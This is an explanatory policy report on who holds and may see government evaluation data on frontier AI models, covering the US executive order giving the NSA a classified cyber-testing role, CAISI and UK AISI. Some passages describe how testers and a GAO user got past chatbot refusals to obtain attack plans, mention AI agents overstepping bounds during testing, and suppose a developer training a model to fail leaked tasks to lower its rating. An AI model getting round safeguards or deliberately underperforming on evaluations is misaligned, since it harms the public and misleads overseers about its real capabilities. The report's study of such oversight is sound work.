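# Evaluation data on frontier AI models held by security agencies: who controls it and who may see it

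## What evaluation data is and why it is sensitive

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since late 2023, several governments, led by Britain and the United States, have run their own tests on such models, often before the developer releases them. They want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluation data includes the test questions, simulated networks, logs of everything the model did, scores, and sometimes previously unknown flaws in real software. Who should keep this data became a political issue in June 2026, when a US executive order (EO 14409) gave the National Security Agency the final say in a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

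The London defence think tank RUSI (2026) defines a third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties or security by an organisation separate from its developer. It also distinguishes the model, which government testers usually want, from the system, which is the model plus the interface, filters and data connections around it in a product.

### Who takes part

The developer has the model and normally tests it first. OpenAI, for example, assessed its GPT-6 Astra model with public and private benchmarks and expert judgement. A government testing body then runs its own tests, and specialist agencies contribute knowledge that the testing body lacks.

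In the United States, the civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed again in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its duties under the new name, but this report calls it CAISI for simplicity. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations and had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other departments take part through a taskforce that CAISI chairs. The taskforce's founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health,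 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

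Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It publishes some of its results. Its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It can draw on the cyber expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ.

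The European Union divides the work differently. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can request information from them. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, advises member states and helps them coordinate on software flaws and incidents, but has no intelligence role. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for such models promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that the Code leaves this word undefined in practice.

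### Why developers switch the safeguards off

A test from late 2026 shows this division of labour. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the testers had not planted a way in. AISI built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model started on an attacker's machine with no login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

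UK AISI ran all of this with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A model on public sale refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters check its inputs and outputs. A tester who meets a refusal learns little about whether the model could have done the task. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released product's guardrails can hide the full extent of what the model can do. Those hidden capabilities matter because attackers find ways around guardrails. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so its staff can study what Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) calls "unmitigated capabilities". One common version is the "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse.

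Testers also use these versions to attack the safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI used helpful-only variants and access to the safety monitor's reasoning to find more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological-weapons safeguards of two OpenAI products, which OpenAI then worked to fix.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards has two drawbacks. The scores do not describe the product the public uses, as AISI warns about its own results. The version is also hazardous, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyber attack. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on incidents in which AI agents overstep their bounds during training or testing. The guidance applies particularly to unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary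 SI incident practices*.

A government can test without the developer's help, but it then measures the product on sale, including its guardrails, and not the full capabilities of the underlying model. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested four commercial chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each chatbot put up some resistance, but the GAO's user got past it and obtained a usable attack plan from each in under 12 hours.

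### Six kinds of data

"Evaluation data" covers materials that differ greatly in who makes them and how much harm they could do if the wrong people obtained them. Model access is, strictly speaking, a means of producing data, but it belongs on the list because disputes about sharing are often about access.

| Kind | Who produces it | What a reader learns | Who could misuse it | How fast it dates |
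|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test materials | Testing body, specialist agencies, contractors | What the test covers and how to pass it; sometimes hazardous knowledge | A developer who trains a model to pass; a weapon-maker | Months as a measure; hazardous knowledge hardly dates |
| Run records | The model, on the tester's or developer's computers | Every step tried, including those that worked | Attackers; rival developers | Attack steps last until defenders close the gap |
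| Scores | Testing body | How capable the model is and, in detailed scores, where it is weak | Attackers choosing a tool; rivals | Often superseded by the next model |
| Software flaws | The model or the testers, with human checking | A way into real software | Criminals; intelligence agencies | Days after a prompt fix; years where nobody patches |
| Developer's confidential information | Developer | Design, training data, how the safeguards work | Rivals; people trying to defeat the safeguards | Until the developer changes the design |
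| Access to the model | Developer | Whatever the model can do | Anyone who gets in or copies it | Until openly available models catch up |

*Test materials* lose their value when they are exposed. In 2026 the company Scale AI and CAISI produced a 600-question test of how models handle chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale's Max Fenkell explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they get better at the familiar questions without a matching gain in the underlying skill. The test's developers therefore withheld its data. Even a secret test loses its value as models improve, because a test that the best model passes every time can no longer rank the best models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent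 five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try.

Some evaluation materials are dangerous in themselves, since a question about nerve agents with an answer key can teach someone about nerve agents. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* concluded that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That is plausible for nuclear and biological weapons but too strong for cyber security, because private firms run and publish serious cyber security tests of their own.

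*Run records* are the full logs of what a model wrote and did. Without them, a tester can mistake a bad run for a good one. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct although the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and only the whole sequence of steps would expose it. In a cyber test, a full log is also a hazard. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, so the log of a successful run comes close to an attack manual. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts can contain information about pathogens or weak points in safeguards, and suggest redaction. Redaction is laborious because the logs are long. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million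 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

A single evaluation score is mostly harmless, but detailed results are more sensitive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, gives the model 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, which means staying hidden from defenders. A defender can infer from the two scores that monitoring is worth the money, and an attacker can infer which part of the job still needs a skilled human.

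Readers also need to know the test conditions to interpret a score such as the 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy. No human defenders were watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a set-up error started the models further inside the network than UK AISI intended.

*Software flaws* lose their sensitivity soonest, but until they are fixed they are probably the most dangerous item. Some are in the AI product itself, such as two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI shipped fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. Other flaws are in ordinary software that a model probes during a test. These take longer to fix, because the tester must find the vendor, the vendor must write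 a patch and thousands of organisations must install it. Until they have, details of the flaw are as useful to an intruder as to a defender.

*The developer's confidential information* reaches testers in large amounts. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models from several stages of development, non-public configurations, internal security information and data from its filter programs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers can also extract some confidential information themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next word fragment, can be enough to reconstruct details of the model's size and architecture.

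*Access to the model* ranges from typing questions at it to altering its internal workings. Testers who work through the developer's servers never have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so they cannot lose them. But if a copy is kept on a government machine, a thief who took it could run the model without safeguards. The damage would lessen somewhat over time as openly downloadable models caught up. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cited UK AISI's work in putting those models four to six months behind the frontier.

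### An invented example

Suppose a testing body gives a new model 100 cyber tasks and runs each task 10 times, producing 1,000 run records. The model succeeds in 430 of the runs, so its headline score is 43%. During the runs, the model also happens to find four previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

Even the headline figure depends on how success is counted. Suppose the model solved 22 tasks on every run, 39 on some runs and 39 on none, with an average success rate of 43%. Its score would be 61% if one success per task were enough, and 22% if only tasks solved every time counted. The 61% figure matters to an attacker who can retry freely. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance might have moved a result) would be about 1.6 percentage points. But ten runs at one task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating the task as the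 unit raises the standard error to about 4 points. Calculating this requires the result for each task.

People who ask the testing body to "share the results" need different things. A minister deciding whether to worry needs the score and a paragraph on the test conditions. A statistician needs the 100 task results, which contain no attack steps but do show where the model is strong. A researcher who suspects that the model cheated, or that it failed only because a tool broke, needs the run records, 430 of which describe a successful attack. Details of the four flaws should go first to the companies that wrote the software, because sending them to anyone else before a patch exists only adds to the risk. The developer's notes on its safeguards are not results, and the testing body may have no right to pass them on. Another country's institute that wants to repeat the test needs the tasks and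 the model, but could do without the first team's records.

### Holding, controlling, seeing and publishing

Holding data means having the files on one's own computers, while controlling it means deciding who else may see it and what they may do with it. The holder normally does both, but the supplier can attach conditions. Under originator control, the holder needs the supplier's consent to pass anything on. A purpose limit restricts the holder to one use, such as safety assessment. EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves room for such terms by making government access to the most capable models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure.

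A developer can also exercise control before any data exists by declining to hand over the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before the September 2026 launch.

Seeing evaluation data is a weaker form of access than holding it, because a visiting expert can read run records in a secure room and leave without a copy. Supplying a model doesn't guarantee that a developer will see the results. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a company might not learn what the government concluded about its own product.

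Anyone can see published data, and publication cannot be undone, but an agency can choose to publish only part of what it holds. The GAO published its finding that all four chatbots had produced usable plans, but withheld the prompts, the "recipes" and the name of the model that produced each plan.

In the invented case, the NSA could hold the 1,000 run records but need the developer's consent to share them. It could also publish the 43% figure and let CAISI's staff read the records on NSA premises. Two people who disagree about whether "the NSA should have the data" may disagree about only one of these four arrangements.

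## How the United States moved model testing into a classified process

Until the summer of 2026, American developers mostly used voluntary agreements with a civilian agency to settle who could test their models and on what terms. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). These gave CAISI's predecessor access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not cover the other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

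Security agencies joined this work early. In November 2024, the institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which the NSA, CISA and others contribute to its tests. The intelligence agencies still relied heavily on the companies. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official recalls that the agencies could look at earlier models, but with "a lot of hand holding" from developers, who explained what they expected each model to do.

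In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allowed models to be evaluated before and after release and supported testing in classified environments. CAISI could therefore take part in classified testing before the NSA received its new role, so the need for secrecy alone does not explain why the government built a separate process.

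In the same announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI had "completed more than 40" evaluations. That is the number of evaluations finished, but people sometimes misreport it as 40 published evaluations.

White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. A copy of NIST's text remains on a press-release service. The agreements seem to have continued, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed all three companies among CAISI's partners in August.

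### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The immediate cause of the order was Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to carry out cyber attacks. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give Mythos to selected partners first, so they could strengthen their defences before wider release. The administration was dismissive of AI safety rules when it took office, but now wanted to see such models early.

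A draft order circulated in May would have set up a voluntary scheme for the government to study new models for 90 days before public release, with the NSA running classified evaluations. President Trump postponed it hours before the planned signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about harming American companies competing with China, CyberScoop reported.

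Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June. The order kept the NSA's classified role from the draft but shortened the government's early access to "up to 30 days". It also counts that period back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, rather than from public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have had access from 1 January under the draft, but only from 30 January under the order. The government may keep its access after the banks receive theirs.

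Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA is thus among the agencies that both assess frontier models and want to use them. The Journal noted that the memorandum's passage on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

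### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of EO 14409 governs model testing. It gives three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI does not appear in the text.

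Under section 3(a), the three departments develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The order names no lead agency, but the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks identifies the NSA as the lead for the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead for the voluntary framework. The process covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 does not cover tests of whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, which NIST still lists among CAISI's duties, along with unclassified cyber tests.

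The same clause directs the departments to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. NIST is on the list of bodies to consult about the system as a whole but not on this shorter list. Read strictly, the clause lets the NSA director set the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as also letting the director decide whether each model meets it, which is the more practical reading because somebody has to apply the threshold.

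Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them. Ropes & Gray adds that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

Under Section 3(a), the agencies also share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This allows them to show results to people outside both government and the company, but the agencies decide when that is appropriate, and neither developers nor researchers can insist on seeing them. The clause does not provide for publication.

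Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive early access.

The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't define any of these, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in because the details were still to be negotiated.

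Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30-day access is therefore voluntary, contrary to some accounts. The clause prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing requirement, but it does not stop Congress from creating one or the administration from using its powers under other laws.

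Those other powers matter to a company deciding whether to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, reported that temporary export restrictions affected the company in June, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. Ropes & Gray also expects informal pressure, because a voluntary scheme that most large companies join tends to become the standard for judging the rest.

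### What the text leaves open

Section 3 is mostly about access to models. It contains very little about the data the tests produce, apart from the line on sharing assessments.

The order does not set how long the NSA may keep records of its cyber tests on a covered model, or whether it must delete them when the developer withdraws the model or the 30 days end. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A deletion deadline would reduce that risk but prevent later checks of the original results.

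The order only partly settles the question of secondary use. Its list of conditions includes "use", which lets the parties write in a purpose limit, but the order doesn't require one or suggest what it should contain. The conditions apply to the government's access to covered models and don't clearly extend to logs and findings that the government creates itself, such as a software flaw that the model finds during a test. Section 2(d) separately sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in which the NSA has a part.

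The order's confidentiality conditions apply only to covered models, but when a developer asks whether a model is covered, the government will normally have to test it to find out. A developer whose model falls below the threshold would need to secure equivalent protection in its own agreement.

Section 3 does not mention foreign sharing, and the order neither permits nor forbids the NSA to pass results to Britain or another ally. It also leaves unclear whether a foreign company or government could be among the "trusted partners". Existing rules on classified information would apply, but a developer cannot learn from the order whether anyone would ask for its consent.

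A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no procedure for contesting the decision, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable in court. The lack of an appeal is less serious because the order attaches no duties to a covered model and the developer can leave the scheme. It would matter more if customers, insurers or other agencies began to treat the designation as a warning.

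The framework the agencies wrote over the summer may answer several of these questions, but the White House has not released it.

### The halt on publication

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, who had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

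The report's sources are people familiar with the matter. The White House spokeswoman it quotes praised Cairncross and called the work a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Later events support the report. By August members of Congress were asking why the publications had stopped, and in November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* stated as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

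That statement is too broad. Several items with CAISI's involvement appeared after the instruction:

| What appeared | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai | After 16 June 2026 | CAISI's findings on a named model |
| Joint assessment with UK AISI | Probably June or later | Findings of the two institutes |
| Guidance on incidents during training and testing | October | Advice to developers and testers |
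| DualChem, the chemistry test built with Scale AI | 28 October | Summary results for about 30 models; questions withheld |
| Draft guidance on measuring uplift | 24 November | Methods, open for public comment |

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the clearest exception, because Z.ai released the model on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The assessment uses CAISI's old name, so it probably appeared before the autumn. The date of the joint assessment with UK AISI is less certain. NIST lists it above updates from late May, which suggests that it came out after them.

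Scale AI announced the DualChem results itself. Its researchers found that models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop. This useful safety information reached the public through a private partner more than four months after the reported halt.

The November draft is about method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure uplift, meaning the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the administration's term for AI.)

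These items fit the Journal's wording better than the Associated Press's. CAISI lost much of its freedom to publish findings about particular models, with at least one exception for a Chinese model, but it continued to publish guidance on how to test. Outsiders can still learn how the US government thinks testers should measure a risk, but they will less often learn the results.

### The unreleased August framework

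The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that industry partners would meet at the White House on 4 August to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

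Semafor's *View* added that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it. Semafor also cited a Politico report, again based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If that is right, the classified process would not cover a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, however capable, and CAISI's unclassified work would remain the obvious place to test it.

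On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. The order does not require the framework to be secret. Section 3(a) makes the benchmarking process classified, but the word "classified" does not appear in section 3(b), which describes the framework. The government could keep the test questions and the threshold secret and still publish the standard terms on which it receives models, including any rules on retention and use. It has not given a detailed public reason for withholding those terms.

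On 27 August DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. This goes beyond section 3(b), which provides access to covered frontier models, and beyond the top American products that Politico's sources described. Wider access would have a practical use, because the NSA cannot know which models cross its threshold until it has tested them. But the deputy director's wish has no legal force, so a developer can refuse, and there is no public list of those that have agreed.

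### The position in December 2026

EO 14409 still governs the process, and the NSA director still makes the determination, but other officials involved have changed. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, resigned after about three months, and Arvind Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, became acting director in August. In November, the administration replaced Cairncross, who had implemented the order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Her post makes her one of the officials the NSA director must consult on the threshold.

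CAISI still has a role in the framework, but the White House has moved to supervise it more closely. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from October carried by CNA, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the agency's independence.

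CAISI was renamed CAISSI after an order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), agencies need not rewrite earlier presidential actions, so EO 14409 keeps its original wording. The Associated Press uses the new name in its November article, but the headline describes CAISSI as the "US center for AI safety", which could be confused with the Center for AI Safety, a private non-profit.

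The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

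The force coordinates policy across government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told AI companies to report incidents, but no published account describes it as having the NSA director's power over the threshold. Clayton still has a role in both bodies, because in his main job he oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

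The force's members also deal with a separate voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies and their auditors will hold the evaluation data these audits produce, and the published commitments do not connect it to the NSA's process.

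The force must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the October announcement.

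## The case for leaving the data with security agencies

The administration has not published a full defence of the classified process under EO 14409. The case for it comes from officials, lawmakers, a few commentators and a think tank that supports the president. They argue that good tests need classified knowledge, that detailed results help adversaries, that tests stop working once they are public, and that early knowledge gives the government time to defend itself. These arguments apply to different kinds of data, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

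### Classified knowledge in the tests

An agency that breaks into foreign networks and defends its own government's networks knows which techniques work against well-guarded targets. A tester without that knowledge has to rely on published research and may build a test that is too easy or measures the wrong skill. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" to deny it the most capable hacking tools. He was talking more about access to models than about writing tests, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

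Officials also seem to believe that the agencies can now do this work without much help. The former official who told CyberScoop about years of close help from developers said the government now feels "prepared enough for you to just give us your tool". The June presidential memorandum on national security called for an AI test range and standard methods of validating systems, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks.

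Some tests can take place only inside the security agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, in which Mythos found weaknesses in some of the government's most sensitive computer systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official who spoke to Finley was more careful, saying that the model may not have been able to exploit the weaknesses in that time. On either account, the run records would amount to a list of possible ways into secret American systems, and there is no good reason to let them circulate.

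The argument applies to test materials that contain secret techniques, and usually to the run records, because logs include the task the model was given. It is much weaker for scores, which need not include any of the task.

It also doesn't cover every useful cyber test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The leading American models scored clearly higher than Kimi K3.

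Security agencies can also use their knowledge to help a civilian tester, as the NSA does through CAISI's taskforce and the NCSC did when it reviewed UK AISI's Zero Energy network. The need for classified knowledge is a good reason for the NSA to write some tests and keep them secret, but not for it to control the results of every test.

### What adversaries could learn

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable, because detailed offensive benchmarks could give malicious actors "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems". A benchmark can help improve a model because a developer can have the model attempt the same tasks thousands of times and reinforce whatever scores well. A hostile state could therefore use a cyber test with an automatic scoring rule to train its own model.

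Detailed results could also help an adversary by showing which model is best at each part of an attack. A criminal could use them to choose a tool, and a foreign intelligence service to decide which unreleased model to steal. Theft is a realistic concern. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that put leading developers at or just below level 3 of a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report.

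Publishing a test result reveals less to attackers if they can already use the model. When a model is on sale or free to download, they can find out what it does by trying it, often cheaply. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model. It also disclosed that DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task and that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Attackers would soon have discovered this themselves, but a company deciding whether to install the model might not have.

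Results for an unreleased model reveal more than results for a released one, since outsiders cannot try the model themselves. Outsiders also cannot use the model unless they steal it, so the added danger comes mainly from thieves. Even thieves may learn little from a bare score beyond what the developer has already announced. Anthropic, for example, described Mythos's hacking ability publicly in April while withholding the model from general release.

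Published reports show that testers can summarise dangerous findings without giving instructions. The GAO named the four chatbots it tested but did not say which one produced which plan. It still disclosed that experts had confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the attacks on the electrical grid would have an effect, FedScoop reported. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes further on chemistry and biology, where the case for secrecy is especially strong. It discloses that models first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended questions in those fields in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%.

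The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a similar distinction in its criticism of the White House. It agrees that the government should withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", or the criteria used in the evaluation.

One possible reason to keep the exact threshold secret is that a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. Secrecy makes this only somewhat harder. The order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, so a determined company could alter the model and ask again. The concern also applies only to the exact threshold and the tasks behind it, so the government could still publish a general description of what it means by a dangerous cyber capability.

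### How published tests leak into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Once someone posts a test with its answers, other people copy it into articles, forums and software collections, and developers may train a later model on one of the copies. That model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Scale AI built a chemistry test with CAISI and withheld the questions because of a related problem, overfitting.

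Leaked tasks can distort a test result. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test without having seen them before. If 20 of the tasks have leaked and the model has memorised the answers, its expected score is 52%, with 20 points from memory and 32 from the other 80 tasks. The testers would think the model more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted a lower rating could instead train the model to refuse or fail the leaked tasks, and the testers would then underestimate the danger. Testers could not detect either error from the score alone, but they could look for it by comparing results on the old tasks with results on new ones of similar difficulty.

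Models can outgrow a test even when it is secret, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with Zero Energy. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used cyber benchmark, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the wider problem in July. Federal agencies were still building the classified benchmark then, and models could outgrow it too.

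Still, keeping a test secret is valuable while the test is in use. UK AISI used 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks for its open-weight study so that it could compare new models with older ones. If recent models had trained on those tasks, part of their apparent progress would have come from memorization, and UK AISI could not easily have told how much.

The leakage argument is therefore strong for questions, answer keys and any run records that reproduce them, but it hardly applies to methods. For example, UK AISI disclosed how many of its 70 tasks fell into each of four difficulty levels, and that each model had five attempts per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Readers can use these details to interpret the results, and disclosing them would not help a model solve the tasks.

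A company such as Scale AI or a civilian body such as UK AISI can keep test questions private, so leakage is also no reason to prefer a security agency. The NSA may be better at resisting theft by a foreign state, which would matter most for questions that contain weapons knowledge. A civilian body holding ordinary test questions needs good security and a policy of not publishing them.

### Time to prepare

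The most widely supported argument is that the government needs to know about a dangerous capability before its enemies can use it. A Semafor columnist who defends the secrecy thinks the real purpose of the August framework is to give the government "a head start on what's coming". A head start could help with offensive and defensive cyber work, which he thinks a government would want to keep private anyway. He adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the public should not assume the government is hiding a reliable safety test.

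DiMolfetta cites New York Times reporting that the NSA has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. According to the same reporting, the agency was also evaluating the model's ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA would therefore have both defensive and offensive uses for what it learned.

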